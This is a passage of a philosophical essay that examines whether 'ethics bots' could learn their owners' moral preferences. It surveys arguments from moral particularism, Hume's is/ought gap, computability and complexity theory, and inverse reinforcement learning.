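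Particularists take this problem seriously. Nate Jackson, who is sympathetic to them, accepts in a 2016 paper that their view would face a serious objection if they could not make sense of moral education, and he looks for help in John Dewey's philosophy of education. Dancy replies in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong* (1999) that his critics have made an invalid inference. Even if we acquire moral concepts from examples, and the examples have to be similar, it doesn't follow that only a believer in general principles can recognise the similarity. A cruel joke, a cruel silence and a cruel present may have nothing in common except cruelty, and someone with the right upbringing can still see it in all of them.

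The underlying claim, which philosophers call shapelessness, is that the actions to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think this conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), Peter Tsu defends shapelessness against them and argues that particularism remains viable. His defence seems compatible with the platitude, since each cruel act can be cruel because of its natural features even if those features differ between acts.

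But particularists accept that people can learn from experience. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, points out that Dancy accepts that people can become competent in some area of life by knowing particular cases. Dancy also accepts that a principle may emerge from these cases as a "reminder" of the kind of importance a feature can have. An ethics bot would need no more than this from its owner's past cases, if it could notice the relevant similarities.

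In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell considered an outsider who makes no attempt to understand why the members of a community admire what they admire. He doubted that such an outsider could learn to predict how they would apply their moral words to new cases. This version of the argument is the most relevant to ethics bots because it is about prediction. However, it does not require the outsider to share the community's admiration, and experiments can show whether a program can make enough sense of that admiration, or can predict moral judgments without doing so.

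The answer probably depends on which records the bot learns from. Somebody's diary may already call a remark cruel or a gift thoughtless, so a bot that reads it does not have to identify cruelty from physical descriptions of events. A grocery receipt contains no moral terms. Shapelessness would therefore be a much greater obstacle for the bot the Etzionis describe, which works mainly from what its owner buys and does, than for one that also reads what she writes.

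McDowell was also describing the judgement of a virtuous person, and most owners of ethics bots will not be perfectly virtuous. Someone who believes that one must never lie may be wrong about morality, but his verdicts on lying are easy to predict. Uncodifiability therefore does not rule out ethics bots, but it suggests that they will do worst with owners whose judgement is most sensitive to circumstances, and in situations that combine familiar considerations in unfamiliar ways.

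### A decision that belongs to someone

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to make an objection that applies whether or not machines follow rules. He argues by comparing cases. In the first, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident, and Adam must decide about his care. If the doctors do no more for Zack, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they persist, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam downloads an app that can reproduce the advice of a panel of ethicists very accurately. He does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

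Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's behaviour shallow. Yet nobody thinks badly of Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, or of Charles, who relies on a good garage to diagnose his car. According to Sparrow, the difference is that anybody could in principle do Brian's calculation for him, whereas Adam's dilemma is his own. If Adam later feels that he chose wrongly, his remorse will be about his own decision, and having taken the best advice available will not comfort him.

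Sparrow thinks that the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. We listen to people who have faced a similar choice and who speak seriously about it, because their lives give their words moral authority. The same sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. Machines lack this authority, in his view, because they have no lives that might show they understand what is at stake, and no faces or bodies expressive enough for us to tell wisdom from its imitation. He also thinks that machines cannot face moral decisions of their own, because we cannot make sense of the idea that guilt might blight a machine's life or forgiveness transform it. He adds that there is no body of ethical truths to train an AI on.

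Sparrow stipulates that the app is accurate, and he would find Adam just as shallow if the app never made a mistake. He objects to what Adam does with the prediction, so his objection cannot show that the prediction is impossible. He also accepts that people can design machines that do better or worse at achieving goals set in advance, and matching the owner's moral preferences is such a goal. He agrees with the Etzionis that responsibility stays with people, and holds that an AI's designers or users must answer for what it does.

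### Hal and Adam

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story so that the machine has learned about Adam instead of ethics. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices and can usually guess how he would respond to something with moral implications. Adam is too distressed to decide about his father, and time is running out. He thinks of tossing a coin, which seems flippant, and then of asking whoever knows him best, which is Hal. He takes Hal's advice, knowing that he is responsible for the decision and will have to live with it.

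Gogoshin thinks this version does not provoke the same criticism, which seems right. Adam treats Hal's answer as information about himself, and that information can be good even if Hal has no moral authority. Gogoshin concedes that Hal may have no values of its own. On most accounts that would disqualify it as a moral agent, but an ethics bot does not need its own values. Gogoshin also defends learning from a tea towel. Someone might read a message on one without knowing who put it there and still conclude that it was worth applying to her own relationships.

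The story stipulates Hal's accuracy, though, so it cannot show that anyone could build Hal. Gogoshin also moves too quickly from Hal's ability to predict what Adam *would* do to the claim that Hal is uniquely placed to predict what he *should* do in light of his values. But Gogoshin says that most moral mistakes come from failings such as weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness and inattention. A program that predicted Adam perfectly would predict those mistakes too. Hal would have to separate the choices Adam stands by from the ones he regrets before it could advise him.

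Sparrow's emphasis on remorse is useful even to someone who rejects his conclusion. If Adam once put a relative in a nursing home and has felt ashamed of it ever since, his shame is better evidence of what he thinks is right than the decision was, but his bank statements would show only that he paid the fees.

Zack presents a similar problem. In Sparrow's example, he is a utilitarian philosopher who has argued throughout his career that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but who has often put his family and friends first. Adam wants to respect his father's values, and Hal's advice is meant to respect them too. A bot trained on Zack's publications would probably recommend letting him die so that three others could live. One trained on how he treated the people he loved might give more weight to his son's wish to keep him alive. Zack could have said which of these values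 he endorsed, but he left no instructions.

One part of Sparrow's argument applies even to a bot that only predicts. He holds that the way people respond to a moral challenge can reveal something new about them and even change the meaning of the choice they face. Adam is stuck, and he may not yet have a preference for Hal to find. If he would form one only by sitting with his father and thinking it through, it isn't in Hal's data, and Hal's success in predicting his other choices is weak evidence that it can predict this one. This problem arises only for serious decisions of a kind the person has not made before, not for routine ones such as when to turn on the air conditioning.

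### From what people do to what they ought to do

The remaining argument goes back to David Hume, who complained that writers on morality slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Kim and colleagues adopt a recent version of the principle, by the philosopher Daniel Singer, that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. A normative statement is one about what is right, good or required. The fact that people behave in racist ways does not imply that they ought to. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it replied with similar messages until the company shut it down.

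*Do androids dream of being good people* applies the same objection to the Moral Machine, an online experiment by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that collected 40 million answers about whom a driverless car should hit when it must hit someone. The essay accepts that the results reflect social customs but denies that a machine trained on them would be ethical, because right and wrong do not depend on how many people choose each option. To keep sadists out of the sample, the researchers would need a moral standard that they had not learned from the survey.

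This is a good objection to a machine that learns right and wrong by observing people. An ethics bot makes a different inference:

1. The owner has said and done certain things.
2. Therefore she probably thinks that people ought to do X.

The conclusion contains the word "ought", but only to report what she thinks. Kim and colleagues classify "Many people find deception to be unethical" as a descriptive statement, in contrast to "Lying is unethical". "This woman finds deception unethical" must then be descriptive too, so logic doesn't rule out inferring it from other facts.

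The essay's account of machine learning also supports the Etzionis' case. It distinguishes learning by objective, as when a program plays chess to win, from learning by imitation, as when a program marks school essays by finding a formula that agrees with expert teachers. A note adds that imitation also has an objective, which is to match the people imitated as closely as possible. That is the wrong objective for a machine meant to discover what is right, but it is nearly the right one for a bot meant to discover what its owner thinks is right, which must match her considered opinions rather than everything she does.

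An ethics bot does rely on an "ought" when it gives an instruction. Getting from "she thinks idling engines are wrong" to "her car ought to turn off its engine" requires the premise that, where the law leaves the choice open, people's machines ought to follow their owners' moral preferences. Kim and colleagues discuss a broader premise, that machines ought to have our values no matter what. They agree that it would complete the inference, and ask what facts could justify it. The Etzionis defend their premise as a view about who should decide such questions, not as a finding from data about people. Someone who rejects it has a reason to oppose ethics bots, but no reason to think them impossible. The system that Kim and colleagues propose could even use what an ethics bot learns, since it combines ethical principles, which supply the "ought", with observed facts, which may include people's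 preferences.

*Do androids dream of being good people* ends with a stronger objection to an ethics bot. The essay argues that ethical life is an aspiration to become a good person, which leads people towards a goal that nobody has fixed in advance, and that a program is in a way closed to novelty. The bot doesn't need to aspire to anything, but its owner may. When she decides to be more generous, all her records still describe how she was before. A bot that learned only from her conduct would keep acting on her old preferences until enough new conduct had accumulated. A bot that also used what she told it could change at once, but it might act on resolutions she doesn't keep.

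An inference from conduct to moral opinion can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research on "bounded ethicality", in which people act against their own moral beliefs under influences they often don't notice. An employer may sincerely believe in treating applicants equally and still favour those who resemble her. A bot that learned from her hiring decisions would wrongly report this favouritism as her moral preference, even though it had made no logical error about "is" and "ought".

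## The arguments from computability and complexity

The philosophical objections to moral machines depend on disputed views of what morality is. Two other arguments start from mathematics. The first is that no program could carry out moral reasoning as people do, and the second is that no program could learn human behaviour in a realistic amount of time.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten stops, but one that searches for an even number ending in 7 never does. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

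Suppose somebody has built a checker that can determine whether any program will stop on a given input. She then writes a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When she gives Contrary its own text, it does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker is wrong either way.

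### The drone that might never decide

Passamonti first puts moral questions in a form a computer could work on, asking whether a given action *x* has a certain moral property, such as being permissible. The psychologists Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene describe moral reasoning as checking a judgement against one's other moral commitments, so he also requires *x* to be consistent with every commitment the agent already has. The machine he has in mind infers its commitments from examples of human conduct, and he thinks nobody can tell from the result how it will behave in a new situation.

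He imagines such a machine flying a military drone. Its commitments are to destroy military targets, aircraft first, to minimise collateral damage and to respect international law. It has already decided to strike an airbase when civilians gather next to the target, apparently as human shields. The drone must now decide whether to strike or abort, and if it never reaches a decision, the strike goes ahead. To guarantee a decision, engineers would need what Passamonti calls a Moral Checking Machine to establish in advance whether the drone's program will finish. He argues that the halting problem makes this machine impossible. He also holds that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in the time available. He concludes that no machine that learns its morality from examples can be a moral agent.

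But Passamonti's engineers need to check only one program, the drone's, and many programs are easy to check. A simple neural network performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions, layer by layer, and then stops. We can therefore be sure that it will give an answer, even though it may contain ten million weights that nobody can interpret and we may have no idea what the answer will be.

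A program that searches without a fixed limit is not guaranteed to stop, but engineers can add a timer. They may be unable to find out whether a program will ever stop, but they can always find out whether it stops within a million steps by running it for that many. If the program hasn't finished when the time is up, the drone could abort. In Passamonti's story, the drone kills the civilians because it strikes by default, and its designers could change that default without solving the halting problem.

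Passamonti would probably reply that falling back on a default isn't deciding. He says that a human operator would always decide, even if the decision was to carry on. But people aren't guaranteed to decide either. In Gogoshin's story, Adam is too distressed to decide about his father, and nobody concludes that he isn't a moral agent. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes the tractable cognition thesis, a general assumption in cognitive science that people can do only what their limited resources allow in a realistic amount of time. If moral agency required a guaranteed answer to every moral question, people would not be moral agents.

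Passamonti concedes that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions, but says there is no certainty that it can compute them all. An ethics bot doesn't need that certainty, and it doesn't have to be a moral agent. If it runs out of time, it can leave the air conditioning as it is or ask its owner. A bot that asked about everything would be useless, but we would have to try one to find out how often it asks.

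### A table of 3,240 answers

As with the twenty yes-or-no questions earlier, computability is no obstacle when the number of possible questions is finite. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In their first experiment, they described each patient by four features:

- decades of life the patient would gain (0, 1 or 2)
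- dependent children (0, 1 or 2)
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis (0, 2 or 4)
- serious crimes committed (0, 1 or 2)

There are 3⁴ = 81 possible patients, so there are 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs of different patients. A table with one entry for each pair, "A", "B" or "no preference", would hold one person's answer to every such question. A program that finds the pair in the table and prints the entry always stops.

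The hard part is filling in the table. Even if she always has a preference, there are 2³²⁴⁰ possible tables, a number with 976 digits. Each session of the experiment had 60 questions, which would fill in less than 2 per cent of the entries even if every question were about a different pair. A patient person could answer all 3,240 questions in about seven hours, at eight seconds each. But the second experiment used five features with four to six values each, which makes 2,880 possible patients and more than four million pairs. At the same speed, she would have to answer day and night for over a year.

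So the bot has to infer most of the entries from a few answers, which requires assumptions about how she chooses. Suppose each feature always counts in the same direction. For example, she might always treat a longer life as a reason to give someone the kidney, and a crime as a reason not to. The bot could learn the four directions from four answers, by asking about pairs of patients who differ in only one feature. It could then fill in the 1,215 entries in which one patient is better in some respect and worse in none. The other 2,025 involve a trade-off, such as an extra decade of life against an extra child.

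A stronger assumption would help with those too. Suppose she gives each feature a fixed weight, so that a second child counts for as much as the first, and chooses the patient with the higher total. Ignoring ties, she could then have at most about 6.6 million different tables, by a standard geometrical count. If each answer ruled out half the remaining tables, 23 answers would be enough to find hers.

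So 60 answers might be plenty, but only if the assumption of fixed weights is true. If she holds drinking against patients only when they have no children, a bot that uses fixed weights will get some entries wrong, and her 60 answers may not include a case that reveals the mistake. The halting problem has no bearing on how closely real people fit such assumptions. We can find that out only by testing the bot's predictions on questions it has not seen.

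### Working out what is right and predicting what someone prefers

Even if a program is certain to finish, it may take too long. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some program solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*². If every program that solves it takes a time that grows faster than any fixed power, as 2ⁿ does, the problem is intractable. For *n* = 40, *n*² is 1,600, but 2ⁿ is more than a trillion.

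Passamonti cites *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), in which Stenseke uses the number of possible combinations of ethical choices to argue that moral problems are intractable. For example, suppose a donor wants to do as much good as possible by funding some of 40 projects, which may help or hinder one another. If their interactions follow no pattern, she may have to compare all 2⁴⁰ combinations.

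The difficulty of finding the best combination of projects doesn't carry over to an ethics bot, which only has to predict the donor's choice. No donor compares a trillion combinations. This one probably reads about a few projects, rejects the ones she distrusts and settles on three by the end of the evening. The bot has to reproduce her process, including its shortcuts. If the tractable cognition thesis is right, that process runs in a realistic amount of time, so a program that copied it could too.

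The difficulty may return when the bot has to act. If she tells it to send her money wherever it will do the most good, the bot learns her preference from one sentence but may still be unable to work out which projects to fund. It would then have to settle for an approximation, as she would.

But the bot has to learn the donor's process before it can copy it, and a process that runs quickly can still be hard to learn from examples. Turing believed this was true of his program on the Manchester computer.

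### The proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They allow the data to come from a single individual, so their claim could cover an ethics bot that learns from its owner's conduct.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect error-free examples of situations paired with what people do in them. She can use any method of learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet, as long as the finished program fits in her computer's memory. The program, *A*, also has to meet only a very low standard:

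Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might display in *s*. The fraction is therefore the success rate of random guessing. If there are two options and a person would choose only one of them, it is one half. The last term, *ε*(*n*), is the margin by which the program must beat guessing, where *n* is the length of the description of the situation. This margin can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to produce such a program every time. The probability that it does so can also shrink as *n* grows, subject to the same kind of limit.

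Van Rooij and colleagues' result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that no tractable method can do this. Their proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody provides a source of examples, each a string of *n* binary digits with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that either some short and efficient program labels every example correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

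Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a tractable method. Anyone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on new examples, repeating this enough times to be confident of the answer. If any of the programs beat chance, a perfect program exists, and if none did, it almost certainly doesn't. This would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

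*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) points out that arguments of this kind depend on assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. One is that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly, even if it is allowed to make random choices and occasional mistakes.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may seem human in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

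### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof addresses a different task from the one van Rooij and colleagues introduce. In their introduction, Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any source that an efficient program could imitate. A method might work well on people and fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction. If the method has to work on every such source, the theorem holds, but it shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

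Guerzhoy replaces human-like AI in the proof with the task of classifying the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing in the proof is specific to people, so it would also show that no program can learn this task, yet programs have learned it. The proof would also show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour also has a structure that an arbitrary source lacks. Someone playing chess, for example, follows the rules of chess. A learning method can exploit structure through its inductive bias, its tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Convolutional neural networks learn well from photographs because their bias suits photographs. Similarly, a method whose bias suited human choices might do well on people even if it did badly on almost everything else. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr Ingenia use any method,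 whatever its bias, but they showed only that every method fails on some source. They needed to show that every method fails on people.

They call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr Ingenia perfect data and other advantages that real engineers lack. Guerzhoy replies that they may also have made her task harder, by requiring her method to work on sources unlike any person. This objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. It doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is.

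Guerzhoy considers whether focusing on specific human behaviours could repair the proof. A person can encrypt a message using a secret list of random digits, and no program could learn to predict the result without seeing the list. He dismisses this example as neither natural nor interesting, because it works by withholding the information that matters. Repairing the proof would require an example of behaviour that is worth learning but that no program could learn.

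Guerzhoy's criticism has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof. Van Rooij does not seem to have changed her mind. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that cannot realistically approximate human behaviour across different areas of life. Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed* quotes her warning researchers not to rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

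### The worst case and the person in front of the bot

When computer scientists prove that a problem is hard, they usually mean that no program can solve all instances of it quickly. Many instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy gives the example of SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. SAT is a standard example of a hard problem, but if each condition mentions at most two statements, as in "either Ann or Bob is coming", a program can solve it quickly however many conditions there are.

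We can apply a worst-case result to an ethics bot only if we know that its owner is one of the hard cases. In Perfect-vs-Chance, any rule that a program could quickly find must do about as badly on the hard cases as tossing a coin. Otherwise the program could use the rule to show that it was not in the second situation, where nothing beats chance. The owner's opinions about kidneys are unlikely to be like this. One obvious rule is to choose the patient who would gain more years of life. If this rule agrees with the owner noticeably more than half the time, a simple program that follows it meets Dr Ingenia's standard for this set of questions.

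She would be a hard case only if she chose like someone who encrypts both patients' details with a secret key and gives the kidney to A if the result is an odd number. She would have a definite answer for every pair, but her closest friends would never learn to guess it. In fact, friends guess one another's moral opinions better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. If it is, the friends' brains already do some of what an ethics bot would have to do.

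The Ingenia Theorem concerns what happens as descriptions of situations get longer, and van Rooij and colleagues accept that very simple cases may be solvable in practice. Twelve binary digits are enough to give each of the 3,240 pairs of patients its own number. Even a repaired theorem would therefore not rule out a bot that deals only with such pairs, or one that only runs an air conditioner. A repaired theorem might matter for a bot meant to handle any moral problem its owner can describe in words.

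Beating chance is also much easier than being reliable. Suppose a simple rule matches the owner's answer 80 times in 100. The other 20 answers might follow from a second simple rule, or they might depend on combinations of circumstances so specific that she would have to answer thousands more questions before any program could learn them. Neither the Ingenia Theorem nor Guerzhoy's objection to it gives any reason to expect one rather than the other.

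## Whether conduct reveals moral preferences

The Etzionis want a bot to learn mainly from what its owner does, because much research has found that attitudes correlate poorly with behaviour. They add that opinion poll results vary with the wording and order of the questions, who asks them, and whether people answer at home or at work. People also don't have to act on the preferences they state, so a man can tell an interviewer that he would pay extra for cleaner petrol without ever having to pay it.

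A weak correlation between what people say and what they do is a good reason not to predict their conduct from their words. But it makes their conduct an equally poor guide to their words, and it doesn't tell us which is closer to what they think is right. A man who says he goes to church but plays golf on Sunday mornings may not care about church, or he may believe he ought to go and feel guilty about playing. His golf is good evidence of how he will spend next Sunday, but it fits both explanations.

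The correlation also depends on which attitude researchers ask about. In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein reviewed the evidence and found that general attitudes predict particular acts poorly, while attitudes to the act itself predict it much better. So to predict whether a woman will turn off her car's air conditioning when she drives alone, it is better to ask whether she thinks she should than whether she cares about the environment. This is a problem for the Etzionis' bot, which infers a general value from her purchases and then derives particular instructions from it.

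### Three readings of one Prius

Suppose the owner has bought a Prius. She may have wanted to cut her emissions, save money on fuel, or win her neighbours' approval. Any of these motives would explain the purchase, but they lead to different choices elsewhere. The table shows how each motive bears on two of the instructions the Etzionis imagine the bot giving her car, assuming that she drives alone and pays for her own fuel.

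| Choice | Concern for the environment | Thrift | Wish for status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a Prius | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay extra for cleaner petrol | Yes | No | No |
| Leave the air conditioning off on a warm day | Yes | Yes | No |

Let *e*, *m* and *v* be the weights she gives to emissions avoided, money saved and admiration gained, and let *E*, *M* and *V* be the amounts of each that an option offers. She takes the option if

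*eE* + *mM* + *vV* > 0.

All three amounts are positive for the Prius, so she buys it whatever positive weights she has, and the bot cannot learn from the purchase how those weights compare. For the cleaner petrol, *M* is negative because it costs more, and *V* is zero because nobody sees it. If she pays an extra 5p a litre but refuses to pay 10p, the bot has learned roughly how much money she will give up for the environment.

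The Etzionis give the bot four other clues, which help because thrift alone can't explain a gift to the Sierra Club. But she might have bought the car to save money, joined the club because her friends belong to it, chosen local food for its taste and avoided Styrofoam because she dislikes how it feels. Most people would find this less convincing than the single explanation that she values the environment, and they would probably be right. Their judgment would rely on a view about how people's motives are usually related, and the bot needs to get that view from somewhere.

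Habit, income and defaults further weaken conduct as evidence of moral preferences. Fifty purchases of recycled paper may all result from one decision the owner made years ago, or from picking up whatever she bought last time. A rich woman may buy the greener product because she slightly prefers it, while a poor woman with strong convictions drives an old diesel because she can't afford anything else. An electricity company may have put its customer on a renewable tariff without asking her, and she may never have looked at the alternatives. A builder could correct for some of this with enough information about the owner's income and the options she turned down, but receipts don't list those options.

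The economist Amartya Sen raised a further problem in "Rational Fools" (1977), which distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you miserable, Sen calls that sympathy, and you may act against torture partly to feel better. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, he calls that commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves them worse off than another available one. Sen complained that economists expect one ranking to describe a person's interests, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices.

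An ethics bot most needs to find conduct that comes from commitment, but the owner's records don't distinguish it from other conduct. One volunteer at a food bank may enjoy the company, while another may wish she were still in bed but think she ought to go. Their diaries look the same. If a bot offered both of them a more sociable way to spend Saturday, the offer would suit the first volunteer but insult the second, because she goes out of duty.

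*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) similarly distinguishes subjective preferences from the ethical priorities that override them, as when a driver wants to get home quickly but social norms and the law limit her speed. It describes two systems that handle both. One compares a model of what someone likes with a separate model of the ethical priorities, and looks for a compromise if the two differ too much. The other can learn from a child's ratings which films the child enjoys, and from a parent's examples which films are off limits. The Etzionis want their bot to infer both tastes and ethics from the same behaviour, which neither of these systems has to do.

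### A planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this when the person may make mistakes.

They describe a person in two parts. The reward, *R*, gives every action in every situation a number according to how much she wants to take it. The planner, *p*, is everything that turns those wants into conduct, including her reasoning, habits and biases. The planner and reward together produce her policy, π, a complete list of what she does in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out the reward and the planner from it.

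At least three simple pairs fit any policy whatever:

- A rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.
- A perfectly perverse planner, which always picks the action with the lowest reward, with the same numbers made negative.
- A planner that ignores rewards and just follows the list, with a reward of 0 for everything.

The first pair implies that the Prius owner wants to do everything she does, the second that she hates all of it, and the third that she has no preferences. Any reward fits her conduct, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that conduct regardless. She might want to melt the ice caps and have a planner that makes her buy recycled paper anyway. More records of her conduct would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every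 situation.

Choosing the simplest pair that fits would not lead to a sensible account of the owner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs above needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. A sensible account would have to contain more, such as how far an irrelevant number can sway the price the owner will pay for a box of chocolates, and why it sways her less when she is buying wine.

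Favoring simpler accounts is no better a way to distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. If a program of 10,000 characters describes her planner and her reward, a program only slightly longer can put a minus sign in front of each. The new pair predicts exactly the same conduct but attributes the opposite values to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three pairs are nearly as simple as possible in any programming language that can briefly express basic operations, such as adding a minus sign. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complicated. In support, they point to how much detail human biases involve, how often people disagree about what is rational, and how long philosophers have failed to find a simple theory of rationality.

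Nobody believes the perverse account of the Prius owner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and that these assumptions don't come from observation or a preference for simpler explanations. They call them normative assumptions and think a machine would need some too. They compare the problem to the gap between "is" and "ought", although the bot's missing premise is about how its owner makes decisions. One line of code could give a bot the assumption that people don't generally pursue the opposite of what they want.

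That line would leave the ordinary cases unsettled. If the owner lets her engine run outside a school, she may see nothing wrong with it or have forgotten to turn it off. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has them. Her aims in the two cases are opposite, but she acts sensibly in both and makes the same move.

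### What later work has added

An observer can have the same trouble with someone who never makes a mistake. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey work by economists and computer scientists who infer preferences from sequences of choices. They assume people pursue their aims rationally, but report that behaviour still doesn't determine a person's rewards without further restrictions.

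One reason is that an observer can often assign a reward to either an action or its result and predict the same behaviour. Suppose a woman gives £100 every year to a charity that plants trees. She may value giving itself, with each gift worth 10 units to her when she makes it. Or she may value the trees, which the charity plants a year later. If she values a benefit next year at nine tenths of the same benefit now, trees worth 11.1 units would motivate her just as strongly, because 0.9 × 11.1 is about 10. The two accounts predict the same gifts as long as the charity always plants the trees. If the charity stops planting, the first account predicts that she will keep giving and the second that she will stop.

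Researchers have two main ways around this. The first is to assume that they already know the reward for one action in every situation, for example that doing nothing is worth zero, and work out the others from it. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make bad predictions when circumstances change. The second is to watch the same person in environments where actions have different consequences. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the rewards, up to a constant. For the tree donor, a year in which the charity planted nothing would be different enough. They also report that some predictions about new circumstances are the same whichever of the possible rewards is correct, so an observer does not always have to choose between them.

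These results depend on having the right model of how people decide. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the model is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own. A bot's calculations would therefore not reveal that its model of its owner's mistakes was wrong.

Even an observer who knows a person's goal may be unable to predict their choices without knowing their beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) is about AI systems, but its mathematics applies to anyone who chooses what they expect to work best. In its example, a system picks one of two treatments, and an observer knows the system's goal and exactly what happened to patients on each treatment. A second drug is then introduced that fixes every patient's blood pressure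 at the same level. Two different sets of beliefs about how treatment, blood pressure and health are connected fit all the earlier data. With the new drug, the treatments' expected success rates are 80 and 20 per cent under the first set of beliefs, and 40 and 80 per cent under the second. The system's choice would therefore depend on which set it held.

The data still let the observer rule out some beliefs. Whatever the system thinks, the first treatment's success rate can't exceed the second's by more than 80 percentage points or fall short of it by more than 40. In other examples the limits are tight enough to rule out a choice, which tends to happen when the new condition was already common in the old data. The bot could therefore know precisely how much the Prius owner cares about emissions and still misjudge what she would do in her car, if it didn't know how much fuel she thinks air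 conditioning uses.

### Assumptions, answers and experiments

The bot could start with a common assumption about human error, that people choose better options more often, with a probability proportional to exp(β*U), where *U* is the value of the option and β measures how reliably the person picks the best. If one of two options is better by 2 units and β is 1, a person picks it 88 per cent of the time, the same as if it is better by 1 unit and β is 2. Her record would therefore look the same whether she cares strongly and chooses carelessly or cares mildly and chooses carefully. The difference matters once the bot moves on to decisions she makes with a different degree of care.

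*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a better assumption, resource rationality, which treats people's errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. A shopper who buys the same brand every week, for example, may be saving herself the trouble of comparing brands. A bot that assumed this would give more weight to choices its owner had thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the assumption may also deal with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It does exclude the perverse planner, since someone who worked hard to get what she wanted least would not be using her attention sensibly.

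Armstrong and Mindermann discussed an earlier version of the idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out. Even if it works, it separates what people want from their mistakes, and an ethics bot must also separate what they think is right from everything else they want. Someone who drives a Prius to save money and someone who drives one to protect the environment may use their time equally sensibly, so how they use it may not show which of them has a moral reason.

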